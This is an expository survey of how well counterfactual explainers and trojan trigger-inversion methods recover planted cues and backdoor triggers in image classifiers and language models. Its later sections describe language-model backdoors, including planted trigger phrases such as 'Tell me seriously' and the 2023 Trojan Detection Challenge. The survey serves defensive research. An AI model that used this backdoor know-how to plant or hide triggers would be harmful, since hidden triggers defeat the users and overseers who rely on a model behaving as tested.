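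The stopping rule ensures that the edit works on the original classifier, but the imitation may not rely on each feature to the same degree as the original does. SCE may therefore favour a different feature from the one the original relies on most.

### A copyright tag, a background and a hospital

Bender and colleagues compared SCE with ACE, DiME and FastDiME on three planted cues. They pasted something like a copyright tag into the bottom right corner of CelebA faces so that the tag correlated with smiling. Each image in Square, a synthetic data set, shows a small square on a plain background. The label depends on the square's brightness, but the background's brightness also predicts the label. They do not state how strong either correlation is. The third data set uses tissue images from Camelyon17, with all the malignant samples from one hospital and all the benign ones from another.

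The table gives results for ResNet-18, a smaller version of ResNet-50. "Changes both" is the share of all attempts that change the predictions of both the classifier and a separately trained copy. This share is calculated here from two published rates. The copy helps screen out noise that changes only one network's prediction.

The "cue ratio" column is the closest measure to a recovery rate. The researchers identify which of two features dominates the classifier's output and how often. They then divide the rate at which counterfactuals change that feature by the rate at which it dominates. If the background dominates in 90% of cases and 45% of the counterfactuals change it, the ratio is 50%. The ratio can exceed 100%. Gain is the share of the classifier's errors that disappears after retraining with the counterfactuals.

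| Data | Method | Changes the prediction | Changes both | Cue ratio | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smile, tag | ACE | 34% | 19% | 70% | 38% |
| | DiME | 89% | 11% | 75% | 3% |
| | FastDiME | 58% | 9% | 87% | 8% |
| | SCE | 94% | 94% | 82% | 70% |
| Square | ACE | 3% | 3% | 37% | 0% |
| | DiME | 32% | 9% | 0% | 9% |
| | FastDiME | 24% | 9% | 7% | −3% |
| | SCE | 100% | 96% | 104% | 93% |
| Camelyon17 | ACE | 57% | 16% | 13% | 7% |
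| | DiME | 93% | 41% | 2% | −4% |
| | FastDiME | 78% | 47% | 65% | 16% |
| | SCE | 53% | 53% | 65% | 22% |

DiME changed the smile classifier's prediction in 89% of attempts, but the change carried over to the copy in only 11% of them. For every method except SCE, counting changed predictions would greatly overstate how often the tag images contain a robust edit.

SCE recovers the background on Square, where the other methods mostly fail. Its advantage is smaller on Camelyon17, where FastDiME has the same cue ratio. The test also favours SCE somewhat, because SCE searches with an imitation of the classifier and the test checks the result with another imitation. With a vision transformer in place of ResNet-18, only about 42% of SCE's attempts with the tag changed both predictions, though this was still the highest of the four.

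The cue ratios for the tag need more caution. Bender and colleagues generally describe the dominant feature as the one that covers more of the image. The tag is small, but it is probably still the dominant feature here because it varies little and is easy to learn. If so, FastDiME has the highest ratio even though few of its edits work on the copy. This may be because FastDiME changes pixels in the right corner without adding or removing a recognizable tag. The ratio also counts only attempts that changed the classifier's prediction, so ACE's 37% on Square is based on very few images.

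These comparisons show that diffusion methods differ greatly from one another. They don't include PE, xGEM or DiVE, so they don't show that diffusion methods in general recover planted cues better than the older ones.

### Does sparsity hide a large cue?

Square has a background cue partly to test whether explainers tend to change features that cover few pixels, which a closeness penalty would encourage. The low ratios for ACE, DiME and FastDiME are consistent with this tendency.

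However, removing the sparsity mechanisms from SCE reduced its cue ratio on Square from 104% to 26%. The reduced method still changed the prediction every time, and 94% of those changes carried over to the copy. So the effect of a closeness or sparsity term depends on the rest of the method. The gain was still 69% without these mechanisms, so images that seldom changed the dominant feature still helped to remove the shortcut.

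Ha and Bender found a clearer example of a large feature that one method showed and another missed. They explained a regressor, a network that outputs a number (here, a person's age) instead of a class. Their pixel-based method, adapted from ACE, mostly changed skin texture. A second method edited a latent code that a diffusion model turns back into a picture, and it often added glasses when making a young person look older.

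Nobody had planted glasses as a cue, so the researchers tested afterwards whether the age estimator relied on them. They used an image editor to add glasses to photographs, and the estimated age rose by seven years on average and by eleven in one case. This is evidence that the glasses did not come only from the explainer's prior, although they tested few photographs and the editor may have changed other details around the eyes. Redrawing the same area without glasses would show how much of the increase came from the editing.

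The researchers had dropped ACE's distance penalty from the pixel-based method because the penalty kept the search from changing the estimated age enough. Making a face look several decades older takes a larger edit than pushing it just across a class boundary, so a penalty that suits a classifier may be too strict for a regressor.

### True and false counterfactuals

Counterfactuals can also serve as training images. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) uses them to correct a classifier with a method called counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD).

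Suppose a smile classifier relies on the copyright tag. The explainer adds a tag to an untagged photograph of an unsmiling person, and the classifier's answer changes to "smiling". A teacher, either a person or another program, compares the two pictures and finds that the mouth has not changed. The method then adds the edited picture to the training set with its original label, "not smiling". This provides another example of an unsmiling person with a tag, a combination that was rare before. After many such additions, the method retrains the classifier.

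CFKD calls this picture a false counterfactual because the person still isn't smiling. A true counterfactual changes the mouth. These terms describe whether the real label has changed, not whether the explanation is correct. If a classifier relies on the tag, a false counterfactual is a correct explanation and counts as recovery of the cue, while a true counterfactual may miss the cue.

In their main tests, Bender and colleagues used 1,000 images and a correlation of 0.96 between cue and label. If half the images have the cue and the two classes are the same size, the cue matches the label in 98% of images, leaving 20 exceptions. The researchers measured accuracy for each of the four combinations of class and cue, then averaged the results. A classifier that always follows the cue gets two groups entirely right and two entirely wrong, so it scores 50%. The original ResNet-18 classifiers scored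 51.3% with the tag, 51.1% on Square and 55.3% on Camelyon17, which shows that they relied almost completely on the planted cues.

After CFKD with SCE, these scores rose to 79.6%, 94.5% and 78.7%. Four of the five methods compared with CFKD received perfect labels for the cue, which CFKD doesn't need. CFKD still beat all of them except on Camelyon17, where one reached 81.3%. It also worked when the cue and the label were perfectly correlated in the training data.

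Most of these results depend on an oracle teacher, a network trained on data without the planted correlation. A user who had such data could instead train a better classifier on it. In a separate test on Square, human teachers also improved the classifier. A teacher that answered at random reduced the classifier's performance to chance.

The random teacher shows that correct labels matter, but it doesn't show that the images must reveal the cue. Replacing SCE with other explainers tests that better. With ACE, the tag classifier reached 79.4%, nearly identical to the result with SCE. On Camelyon17, ACE brought no improvement.

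The most direct evidence of recovery in this study is a set of example images from before and after correction. The smile counterfactuals change the tag before correction and the facial expression afterwards. Since the diffusion model stays the same, this shift is expected if the explainer follows the classifier. But the researchers chose the examples and did not count how often each change occurred.

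*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* tests correction under harsher conditions by keeping the planted correlation in the validation data, which researchers use to choose settings and decide which version of a network to keep. In many earlier studies, these data contained enough exceptions to the correlation to make those choices easier. The smile classifier with a watermark, described in the first section, comes from the reproducibility study.

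CFKD improved classifiers more consistently than the other methods in the study, but there were too few exceptions to choose settings reliably. This ranking is evidence that counterfactuals can help remove a shortcut. It does not measure how often a person looking at a counterfactual would recognize the watermark. The study is also not an independent check, because both of its authors worked on CFKD.

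### Repairing a classifier without showing the cue often

In *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026) repeated some of the comparisons and introduced a new method, DiDAE. The table compares the gain on Square across the SCE, CFKD and DiDAE studies. The CFKD figures are calculated from the published accuracies, and the DiDAE figures are the average and spread of four runs.

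| Explainer | SCE study | CFKD study | DiDAE study |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 0% | 0% | 39% ± 39 |
| DiME | 9% | 0% | 69% ± 4 |
| FastDiME | −3% | 76% | 66% ± 7 |
| SCE | 93% | 89% | 91% ± 1 |

SCE's result is stable, but the other explainers' results depend heavily on the training procedure. ACE's average and spread are consistent with two successful runs and two failures. A single figure for gain is therefore a poor summary of their performance.

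In the DiDAE study, DiME found an edit that changed the predictions of both the classifier and its copy for only 8% of the Square images, yet its counterfactuals removed 69% of the errors. Bender and colleagues suggest that a few good images may be enough to correct a classifier on simple data. An explainer that usually fails can therefore still produce a large gain, but a person who looked at five of its images might miss the cue.

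They also point out a weakness in testing edits on a copy. Some patterns fool every network trained on the same data, so an edit can affect the copy too and still show a person nothing useful.

In their hair-colour test, gender predicted whether the classifier should answer "blond" for 98% of the training faces. SCE changed both predictions for 96.5% of faces, but often by adding masks and textures that do not belong on a face. DiDAE changed both for only 59%, but its edits usually altered hair colour or gender recognizably. The gain was 36% for DiDAE and 23% for SCE, although SCE had only one run. The researchers still consider a blinded study with human judges necessary.

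### One direction at a time

DiDAE doesn't search with the classifier's gradient. It uses a foundation model, a large network trained on varied data that serves as a basis for many tasks. The foundation model turns a picture into a list of numbers z. A dictionary supplies directions v_k in the space of these numbers, each of which ideally stands for one concept, such as hair colour. DiDAE moves z along one of them,

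z′ = z + δ_k v_k

and a diffusion model turns z′ back into a picture. The size of the move δ_k takes the picture as far along that direction as any image in a validation set. To decide which way to move, DiDAE uses a simple linear approximation of the classifier, w·z + b. The edit changes its score by δ_k(w·v_k), so the sign of w·v_k shows which way leads towards the other class.

DiDAE can also rank all the directions in a dictionary. For each direction that seems able to change the class, it generates edited pictures and runs the real classifier on them. A picture counts only if the classifier's prediction changes and a second pass through the foundation model shows that the intended feature changed.

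The researchers planted jets of water as a cue in a classifier that separates fireboats from lifeboats. Of the dictionary's 6,144 directions, the one for water jets ranked first. Moving along it changed the class of 444 images in the linear approximation. The real classifier's output changed for 109 of the generated images, and 92 passed the final check. A direction automatically named "hertfordshire" seemed nearly as important in the approximation, with 309 changes, but only four of its images passed the final check.

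This is good evidence that the checks improve the ranking, but weaker evidence that DiDAE can find an arbitrary cue. The researchers had used the same water-jet direction to select the training photographs, so the dictionary was certain to contain the answer. For this reason, Bender and colleagues call the result a check on the ranking and not a discovery.

A synthetic test gave a similar result. Each image contained about four three-digit numbers, drawn from 1,000 possible ones, and the classifier was supposed to detect 128. The researchers made 713 a misleading cue. DiDAE ranked the directions for these two numbers highest and scored all others zero. A person or an oracle still had to decide which of the two was legitimate. After correction with CFKD, average group accuracy rose from 74% to 87%. On the boats it rose from 95.5% to 98.1%, mostly because of better results on images without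 a water jet.

### Steering the edit away from the cue

Fathi and colleagues instead wanted counterfactuals for chest X-rays that change the signs of disease and leave a known artefact alone. The disease was pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. They planted a black dot with a radius of nine pixels in the centre of most images of patients with effusion and a minority of images of healthy people, at a stated ratio of 90 to 10. The classifier was a DenseNet-121.

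It relied almost entirely on the dot. It detected effusion in 97% of patients whose images had a dot and in 2.2% of those whose images did not. It correctly classified 100% of healthy people without a dot and 8% of those with one.

A diffusion search guided only by the classifier and by closeness to the original image changed the classifier's prediction in 90% of cases. A separate network that detects dots gave the same answer before and after the edit for only 26% of the images, so the search added or removed the dot in about 74%. This search was the baseline that the researchers wanted to improve on, but it is one of the clearest recoveries of a planted cue by a diffusion method.

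The full method, DeCoDEx, adds the dot detector to the search. The loss becomes

L = λ_c L_class + λ_d L_det + λ_p L_perc

where L_class favours the new class, L_perc keeps the image close to the original, and L_det penalizes any change in the detector's verdict on the dot. When the classifier's gradient would remove the dot, the detector's gradient pushes back. The prediction now changed in every case, while the detector's answer stayed the same for 98% of the images.

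In a second data set, the artefacts were real support devices such as tubes and pacemakers. The classifier relied much less on these, with accuracy ranging from 75% to 93% across the four groups, so most correct counterfactuals would have changed something else. The baseline changed the detector's answer in only 24% of cases, but this does not mean that it missed the cue more often.

Keeping the artefact in place is useful for making training images, because a healthy-looking X-ray with a dot belongs to a group that is rare in the data. The table shows the accuracy in each group after the researchers added counterfactuals to the training set. Group DRO is a training method that concentrates on the group with the most errors and requires labels showing which images have the dot.

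| Training | Effusion, dot | Effusion, no dot | Healthy, dot | Healthy, no dot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97% | 2% | 8% | 100% |
| Ordinary + 200 baseline images | 99% | 0% | 17% | 100% |
| Ordinary + 200 DeCoDEx images | 91% | 12% | 53% | 98% |
| Ordinary + 400 DeCoDEx images | 94% | 27% | 61% | 98% |
| Group DRO | 90% | 62% | 56% | 88% |
| Group DRO + 200 baseline images | 97% | 8% | 33% | 99% |
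| Group DRO + 200 DeCoDEx images | 91% | 70% | 61% | 80% |

DeCoDEx images helped in both rare groups, but ordinary training with 400 of them still missed most cases of effusion without a dot. With the support devices, adding 600 images to ordinary training improved the rare groups by only about one percentage point.

The baseline images, which show the cue, made the classifier much worse at detecting effusion without a dot under Group DRO, probably because of their labels. Suppose the search removes the dot from a sick patient's X-ray and the classifier's prediction changes to "healthy". Adding the edited image to the training set as "healthy" would train the classifier to ignore the effusion that is still visible. CFKD would keep the label "effusion", so the same image would train the classifier to ignore the dot.

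A successful DeCoDEx image is a misleading explanation of the original classifier. The dot is unchanged, the lungs look healthier, and the prediction has switched to "healthy". A radiologist would reasonably conclude that the classifier recognizes effusion, although it misses 98% of patients with effusion when the dot is absent. The search may have amplified a weak response to the disease or used faint changes elsewhere. Fathi and colleagues acknowledge that their method makes minor changes throughout the image.

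The user also has to specify which artefact the detector protects, so DeCoDEx can't reveal an unknown one. It can show which other features could change the prediction if the dot stayed the same. Its image should appear beside the one generated without the detector, in which the dot disappears, so that readers don't mistake the result for the classifier's usual behaviour.

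## Is a trigger found by optimization the trigger that was planted?

Unlike DeCoDEx, which requires the user to know which artefact to protect, trigger inversion is for a user who has only a suspect network and some correctly labelled images. The pattern it returns may not be the trigger that somebody planted, but researchers can check this when they have planted the trigger themselves.

### A mask and a pattern for every class

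*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) introduced the method that most later work builds on or competes with. It treats a trojan as a shortcut. Making a traffic-sign network without a trojan classify every kind of sign as a stop sign should take a large change to the image. If a white square of 4 by 4 pixels is enough, the smallest change that works for that class can be no larger than the square.

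Neural Cleanse describes a possible trigger with two sets of numbers. The pattern Δ gives a colour for every pixel, and the mask m gives every pixel a value from 0 to 1. The program applies them to an image x like this:

x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·Δ

Where the mask is 1, the pattern replaces the image, and where it is 0, the image stays as it was. For a class t, the program then looks for the m and Δ that minimize

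ℓ(t, f(x′)) + λ|m|

over all the clean images at once. Here ℓ is the classifier's error with respect to class t, and |m| is the sum of the mask's values, so a solid 4 by 4 square has a size of 16. The program adjusts λ as it goes, to make sure that the result sends more than 99% of the images to class t. It repeats the search for every class and checks whether any class needs an unusually small mask.

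Suppose a network has seven classes and the searches end with mask sizes of 15, 60, 64, 68, 70, 75 and 80 (invented numbers). The median is 68. The sizes differ from it by 53, 8, 4, 0, 2, 7 and 12, and the median of these differences is 7. Neural Cleanse multiplies this by 1.4826, which makes it comparable to a standard deviation, and gets 10.4. Each class's anomaly index is its distance from the median divided by 10.4. The first class has an index of 5.1 and the second has 0.8. The method flags classes with small masks and an index above 2, so it flags only the first.

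Wang, Yao and colleagues tried this on six trojaned image classifiers and their clean versions. The highest index was above 3 in every trojaned network and below 2 in every clean one. The method always flagged the right class, but in a face-recognition network with 1,283 classes it also flagged 23 others.

### Working is not the same as matching

A found trigger can succeed in two senses. It is effective if it makes the network give the trojan's output, and it matches if it resembles the planted trigger. The search optimizes effectiveness directly, so it is unsurprising that found triggers are effective. All the triggers Neural Cleanse found worked on more than 97.5% of images, slightly better than the planted ones, which worked on more than 97%.

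The table shows how well the found triggers matched the planted ones. In the first four networks, the planted trigger was a white square in the bottom right corner. The last two networks came from another research group, which had designed its triggers to excite particular neurons strongly. The last column gives the rise in activation with the found trigger as a share of the rise with the planted one, for the 1% of neurons in the second-to-last layer that matter most to the trojan. These shares are calculated from the published averages.

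| Network | Planted size | Found size | Position | Neuron activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 16 | 12 | Same | 85% |
| Traffic signs | 16 | 15 | Same | 87% |
| Faces, YouTube | 25 | 23 | Same | 84% |
| Faces, PubFig | 576 | 171 | Same | 68% |
| Faces, square trigger | 3,481 | 311 | Different | 40% |
| Faces, watermark trigger | 3,598 | 574 | Different | 45% |

For the first three networks, a person who saw the found trigger would have a good idea of what to look for. The found triggers for the last two networks worked, but a person who saw them would look in the wrong part of the image for something much too small.

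Wang, Yao and colleagues give two reasons for the smaller mismatches. The network may not have learned the exact shape and colour of the trigger, and the penalty on size removes any pixels that aren't needed to set off the trojan. They attribute the larger mismatches to the other group's method of planting trojans by exciting a few chosen neurons. This has side effects on other neurons, so a wider range of patterns sets off the trojan, and the search returns the smallest of them.

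An optimized trigger can change the network's answer without matching the planted one. Suppose the planted trigger is four white pixels, each of which raises the score of the target class by 3, and the network changes its answer once the score has risen by at least 8. Any three of the four pixels are enough, so four smaller triggers also work. Now suppose that training has also left the network sensitive to two pixels on the other side of the image, each of which raises the score by 4. Those two also work, and they have the lowest size penalty because they form the smallest working trigger. A better optimizer would only find them more reliably, because nothing in the objective favours the planted pixels.

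### Four to six kinds of trigger in one network

Harikumar, Le and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Backdoor Detection in Neural Networks*, measured how common such alternatives are. Their method, the Scalable Trojan Scanner, looks for a patch that makes the network give nearly the same probabilities for every image, whichever class those probabilities favor, rather than searching class by class.

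The researchers trained ten traffic-sign networks, each with its own trigger of 2 by 2 randomly coloured pixels, and ran the search 50 times on each network from different starting patches. The searches produced different patches that were about equally effective, but only some resembled the planted trigger. Grouping each network's 50 patches by similarity usually gave four to six clusters.

This search was easy by the field's standards. A patch of 2 by 2 pixels in three colours is only 12 numbers, while an adversarial patch or a generator's latent code usually has many more. If a search over even 12 numbers can return several distinct answers, a single run of a larger search is weak evidence about what was planted.

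Harikumar and colleagues also checked whether one of the clusters contained the planted trigger. For each network, they compared the trigger with the recovered patch closest to it. The typical difference in colour value (root mean squared error) ranged from 0.12 to 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, and averaged 0.17. They describe these patches as almost identical to the triggers.

That assessment seems generous. Two patches of random colours differ by about 0.41 on this measure, and the best of 50 random patches would come within roughly 0.25 of a given trigger by chance. The recovered patches are closer than that, so the search did recover something of the original. But the researchers could identify the closest patch only because they knew the trigger. A user with 50 equally effective patches could not tell which cluster resembled it.

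The researchers think the extra clusters come from training. The network is trained to give the same label to real stop signs and to other signs with a patch on them, and learning to group such different images may also lead it to give that label to inputs that are neither. The researchers did not test this explanation.

### Triggers that are not patches

The equation for x′ puts the same pattern in the same place on every image, but many triggers don't work that way. Of the 20 methods for planting trojans that Wu and colleagues implemented, 13 alter the whole image and six tailor the trigger to each image. Only six of the 20 use a trigger that is both local and the same for every image.

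A trigger that covers the whole image can still fit the equation if it is a fixed pattern, such as faint stripes, because the mask can take a small value everywhere. The size penalty then makes it harder to find. A trigger that depends on the image doesn't fit at all. For example, a trojan might respond to a slight warp that shifts everything one pixel to the left. Each pixel then takes its neighbour's value, which differs from photograph to photograph, so no fixed Δ can reproduce the warp. A style such as elephant skin also changes each image differently. This may be why Casper and colleagues still got images that looked like noise when they relaxed TABOR's size penalties for their style trojans.

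Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, moved part of the search inside the network. They divided the network into a first part A, which turns an image into inner activations, and a second part B, which turns the activations into a prediction. They plotted the activations of networks with six kinds of trojan and found that the neurons most involved in the trojan took similar values on almost all triggered images, whatever else the images showed, even though the trigger itself may look different in each image.

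Their method, FeatureRE, searches for this constant signature. The mask m now selects inner neurons instead of pixels, and a small image-to-image network F takes the place of the fixed pattern, so that it can change each photograph differently. The method minimizes

ℓ(t, B((1 − m)·a + m·p))

where a = A(x) is the photograph's own activations and p is the average of the selected activations over all the images that F has altered. Three constraints keep the search from going anywhere it likes: F must leave each photograph looking similar to the original, the selected neurons must respond to all the altered photographs in nearly the same way, and the mask must select few neurons. If inserting p changes the prediction to t for more than 80% of the images, the method declares the network trojaned.

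Detection accuracy averaged 93% in tests with several kinds of trojan, including image filters and warps. To repair a network, the researchers reversed the sign of the selected neurons' activations. This reduced the trojans' average success rate to 0.26%, hardly affected accuracy on ordinary images, and required only ten clean images per class.

These are large improvements in detection and repair, but they are weaker evidence of recovery, because neither figure measures whether F reproduces the planted style. The test for a trojan inserts the averaged activations directly into the second part of the network, rather than running F's images through the whole network and checking the answer. A user learns that a certain group of neurons can override the rest, and which class they lead to, but may still not know that the trigger is elephant skin.

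### A thousand trojans in a language model

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A search over text has to replace whole tokens, because a token can't be adjusted slightly the way a pixel can. The search usually uses gradients to find promising replacements and then tries some of them.

The Trojan Detection Challenge 2023, a competition at the NeurIPS conference, tested how well such searches recover planted triggers. The organizers planted 1,000 trojans in each of two language models, with ten different triggers leading to each of 100 target texts. Entrants received all the targets and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find the triggers for the other 80. They had full access to the model and up to two days of computing on a high-end graphics processor.

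The scoring kept effectiveness and match apart. Recall measures the match. For each true trigger y, the organizers took the most similar of the submitted triggers x and averaged the results:

recall = average over y of [ max over x of BLEU(x, y) ]

REASR (reverse-engineered attack success rate) measures effectiveness as the average BLEU score between what the model writes after a submitted trigger and the target text. BLEU measures, from 0 to 1, how much two texts overlap in words and short runs of words.

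Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*, compare six results on the smaller model, which has 1.4 billion parameters.

| Method | Recall | REASR |
|---|---|---|
| PEZ | 0.105 | 0.052 |
| GBDA | 0.116 | 0.056 |
| UAT | 0.131 | 0.030 |
| GCG, standard version | 0.109 | 0.068 |
| ARCA | 0.077 | 0.358 |
| GCG, winning team | 0.167 | 0.987 |

The winning team's triggers made the model produce the target almost perfectly, and most entrants came close, according to Maloyan and colleagues. Nobody did well on recall. Random sentences of the same kind as the example triggers overlap with the true triggers by chance, and Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models to Input*, gives their recall as about 0.14. The earlier paper gives a range of 0.14 to 0.17, which includes the winning score. The other five methods all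 had lower recall than the random sentences.

Even the small advantage of 0.027 may not come from the model, because the winning score depended partly on how teams chose what to submit. One team found that its searches finished much sooner when they started from a known trigger for another target, even an unrelated one, so it filled its starting pools with the example triggers. It also dropped triggers that were too similar to others on its list. Either step could raise the accidental overlap with the true triggers.

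BLEU is a strict measure because it gives a low score to a found trigger that has the right meaning in different words. Better evidence that the searches were not just falling a little short comes from entrants who started from the planted triggers themselves and found that small changes often made them more effective. A search that began at the planted trigger would therefore often have moved away from it. The organizers planted the trojans more tightly in the final models, which helped somewhat, but the planted triggers were still not consistently more effective than slightly altered versions.

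Maloyan attributes the gap between recall and REASR to the very large number of possible texts, and suspects that the gap grows with model size. The experiments used only the 1.4-billion-parameter model, so they did not test this suspicion.

### Separating the trigger from words that naturally work

More recent studies have recovered planted phrases, but in a narrower setting. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) ranks possible trigger words for models with the planted phrase "Tell me seriously". The word "seriously" ranked in the top five for all five models listed, but alongside unrelated words such as "relief", "honest" and "blast", so a user would have no obvious reason to choose it over the others.

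In *CSO-LLM*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) explain why other words compete with the planted trigger. They note that earlier methods for inverting triggers in language models had not been shown to find the true ones. In their main example, a language model sorts film reviews into positive and negative, and a trojan makes it answer "positive" whenever "Tell me seriously" follows the review. When they ranked about 30,000 single tokens by how strongly each pushed negative reviews towards "positive", "seriously" came 830th. Words such as "Effective" and "adept" came first, because they sound positive and would sway a clean model too.

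Their remedy is a penalty, which resembles the one FEUD and RFLA-Gen2 use for images. They measure how a candidate phrase z shifts the model's inner activations, and compare the direction of this shift with the direction from negative reviews to genuinely positive ones. If the two agree, the phrase is probably working through ordinary sentiment. The score to minimize is

J(z) = M(z) + λC(z)

where M(z) is lower the more the phrase favours the target answer, and C(z) is the average agreement between the two directions. "Effective" has an M of 0.241 and a C of 0.327, while "seriously" has 0.798 and 0.100. With λ = 50, their totals are about 16.6 and 5.8. The penalty moved "seriously" from 830th place to second and "Effective" from first to 2,354th.

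The full method builds phrases one token at a time and keeps the best 20 at each stage. It was tested on ten trojaned versions of a four-billion-parameter model that sorted questions into seven topics, each with a three-token trigger. It recovered 25 of the 30 trigger tokens when the trojans were planted one way and all 30 when they were planted another way. Without the penalty, the same search recovered 5 and 8, respectively. *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026) applies the approach to trojans that make a model's answers longer. It recovered 24 to 30 of 30 tokens on four models for the trigger "Tell me seriously", and 14 to 19 of 20 for "Briefly", where the baseline method recovered none.

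So the failure in the 2023 competition does not mean that planted text can't be recovered. The tasks differ in ways that probably matter. In the review example, the phrase has to work after many different reviews, which rules out many accidental solutions, whereas in the competition the trigger was the whole input and had to produce only one text. The recent triggers are also very short, and each model has one trojan instead of a thousand. Li and colleagues tested only models that choose from a fixed list of answers, and their search took about 23 hours even for a model with 0.6 billion parameters.

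The penalty can also make the method miss a trigger that really does sound positive. When the researchers planted "fabulous magnificent", the method detected none of the ten trojaned models. They argue that such a trojan is easier to notice by other means, because many other positive words partly set it off.

More information about the output can also narrow the search. *GPT, But Backwards* (2025) reports recovering some planted triggers from the model's output logits, the scores for every possible next token. Many inputs can produce the same text, but far fewer should produce the same full set of scores. The method helps only a user who already has the scores that the true trigger produced.

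### Is a working substitute enough?

People who build defences against trojans can fairly object that their goal is to find out whether a network is safe to use and, if it isn't, to fix it. If a found trigger reveals that a network has a trojan and helps to remove it, the exact shape of the planted trigger hardly matters.

A found trigger can be used to flag a trojaned network without matching the planted one, as long as clean networks don't have equally effective triggers. In Harikumar and colleagues' tests, they didn't. The researchers measured entropy, or how widely the predictions spread over the classes, with the found patch in place. It averaged 4.95 for clean traffic-sign networks and 0.004 for trojaned ones. A threshold between the two sorted all 100 networks correctly, even though some of the patches looked nothing like the planted triggers.

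In other tests, substitute triggers were less useful for telling trojaned networks from clean ones. On the same 100 networks, Neural Cleanse had an F1 score of 0.68, a measure that combines misses and false alarms. Since its index was far above the threshold for every trojaned network, this score implies that it also flagged about 47 of the 50 clean ones. The comparison comes from a competing method's designers, however, and their triggers worked anywhere in the image, which Neural Cleanse does not assume. In Li and colleagues' review example, the best three-token phrase gave an average margin of 0.999 in favour of the wrong answer on a trojaned model and 0.997 on a clean one. A phrase that works is no evidence of a trojan if a clean model has one that works just as well, because networks also use features that nobody planted. For the same reason, a REASR of 0.987 is little evidence of tampering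 unless the same search has been run on an untampered model for comparison.

The usual way to repair a network is to add the found trigger to clean examples, keep their correct labels, and train the network further until it ignores the trigger. *BadLLM-TG* (2026) does this for text, using a language model to generate the triggers. *InverTune* (2025) uses a reconstructed trigger to locate the compromised parts of models that connect images with text, then adjusts those parts. FeatureRE's 0.26% is strong evidence that a repair can work without a recognizable picture of the trigger. Similarly, DiME's counterfactuals improved the Square classifier even though they rarely showed the background.

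A substitute trigger should help with repair to the extent that it affects the network in the same way as the original. The neuron activations in the Neural Cleanse table suggest that this similarity varies. The trigger found for the digit network activated the trojan's neurons almost as much as the planted square did, while the one found for the square-triggered face network activated them less than half as much. Training against one of several clusters of patches might also leave the others effective. Researchers can check the repair by applying the planted trigger afterward. A user who never had the planted trigger can test only with the found one, and the repair has already trained the network to ignore it.

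Some tasks require the original trigger. Li and colleagues mention catching attackers who try to use the trojan and cleaning the contaminated training data. Someone who has recovered the trigger "Tell me seriously" can search the training data for it, find the altered examples, and perhaps learn who supplied them. A string of unrelated tokens that produces the same output would probably not appear in the data.

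## What happens when nobody knows which cue to look for?

Someone who already suspects that a network relies on a hospital tag hardly needs an explainer, because they can add tags to X-rays and count how many predictions change. Explainers should be most useful to people who have no such suspicion, but most planted-cue tests give the viewer some help finding the cue.

A person can confirm a cue by checking whether the explanation supports a feature they already have in mind. They can recognize a cue by picking it from a list, as participants did in the eight-option test of synthesized images. The hardest task is naming the cue without seeing any candidates. A round yellow blob may be enough for someone to pick a smiley emoji out of eight pictures, but without the pictures they might say "lemon".

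### Explanations with and without the cue

Adebayo and colleagues designed their study around the difference between confirming a suspected cue and naming an unknown one. Their example is an engineer who receives a finished network for detecting knee arthritis and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital tag. They planted the tag, the stripes and the background blur in networks for three tasks: estimating age group from hand X-rays, grading arthritis from knee X-rays, and telling ten breeds of dog apart.

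The tests covered attribution maps, concept activation and training-example ranking. None of these methods optimizes an input, so the results apply to feature visualizations and counterfactual images only by analogy.

The researchers made three comparisons of attribution maps using SSIM, a measure of how alike two images look. They treated scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high.

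- **Known cue:** They take an image with the cue and compare the map from a network that relies on it with an ideal map that marks only the cue. A high score is good.
- **Unknown cue:** They take an image without the cue and compare the maps from a network that relies on it and a normal network. A high score means that the user would see nothing unusual.
- **False alarm:** They compare the same two networks' maps for an image with the cue. A high score means that the map looks much the same whether or not the network relies on the cue.

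The table shows the range of scores across four attribution methods.

| Task and cue | Known cue | Unknown cue | False alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hands, tag | 0.65–0.81 | 0.35–0.75 | 0.51–0.68 |
| Knees, tag | 0.47–0.76 | 0.32–0.66 | 0.45–0.69 |
| Dogs, tag | 0.71–0.88 | 0.39–0.64 | 0.59–0.73 |
| Hands, blur | 0.13–0.21 | 0.24–0.64 | 0.47–0.51 |
| Knees, blur | 0.13–0.31 | 0.22–0.67 | 0.33–0.58 |
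| Dogs, blur | 0.29–0.35 | 0.33–0.71 | 0.47–0.73 |

When the image contained a tag or stripes, the maps marked them fairly well, but they barely marked the blur.

Even a map that marks the tag may not confirm that the network relies on it. Adebayo and colleagues also compared the normal networks' maps with the ideal one. On the dog task, the simplest method, which maps how sensitive the class score is to each pixel, scored 0.76 for networks that ignored the tag and 0.71 for networks that relied on it. A user who suspected the tag would have found support in both cases.

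The scores for unknown cues are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps give no warning when the user has only images without the tag. But the two networks' maps did differ: three of the four methods scored between 0.32 and 0.42 for the tag, which is weak or nearly weak similarity on the researchers' scale. Determining whether this difference could serve as a warning would require comparing two normal networks trained from different random seeds. One attribution method did distinguish all four of Denain and Steinhardt's spurious-cue networks through this kind of comparison, though such a difference does not identify the cue.

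Concept activation starts from images that the user supplies to illustrate a concept, such as a wrist or a tag. The method finds the direction in the network's inner activations that separates these images from others, then measures how much moving in that direction raises the score of a class. When the researchers supplied images of tags or stripes, the method distinguished the networks that relied on them from normal ones, but it was less successful with blur. When they supplied only images of the parts of the hand that a radiologist would examine, the method's scores for the two kinds of network did not differ detectably.

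An automated version cuts images into segments and treats each one as a possible concept, so the user doesn't have to think of the tag. In a test by Adebayo and colleagues, the segmentation isolated the tag in only 25% of examples and was ineffective for stripes and blur.

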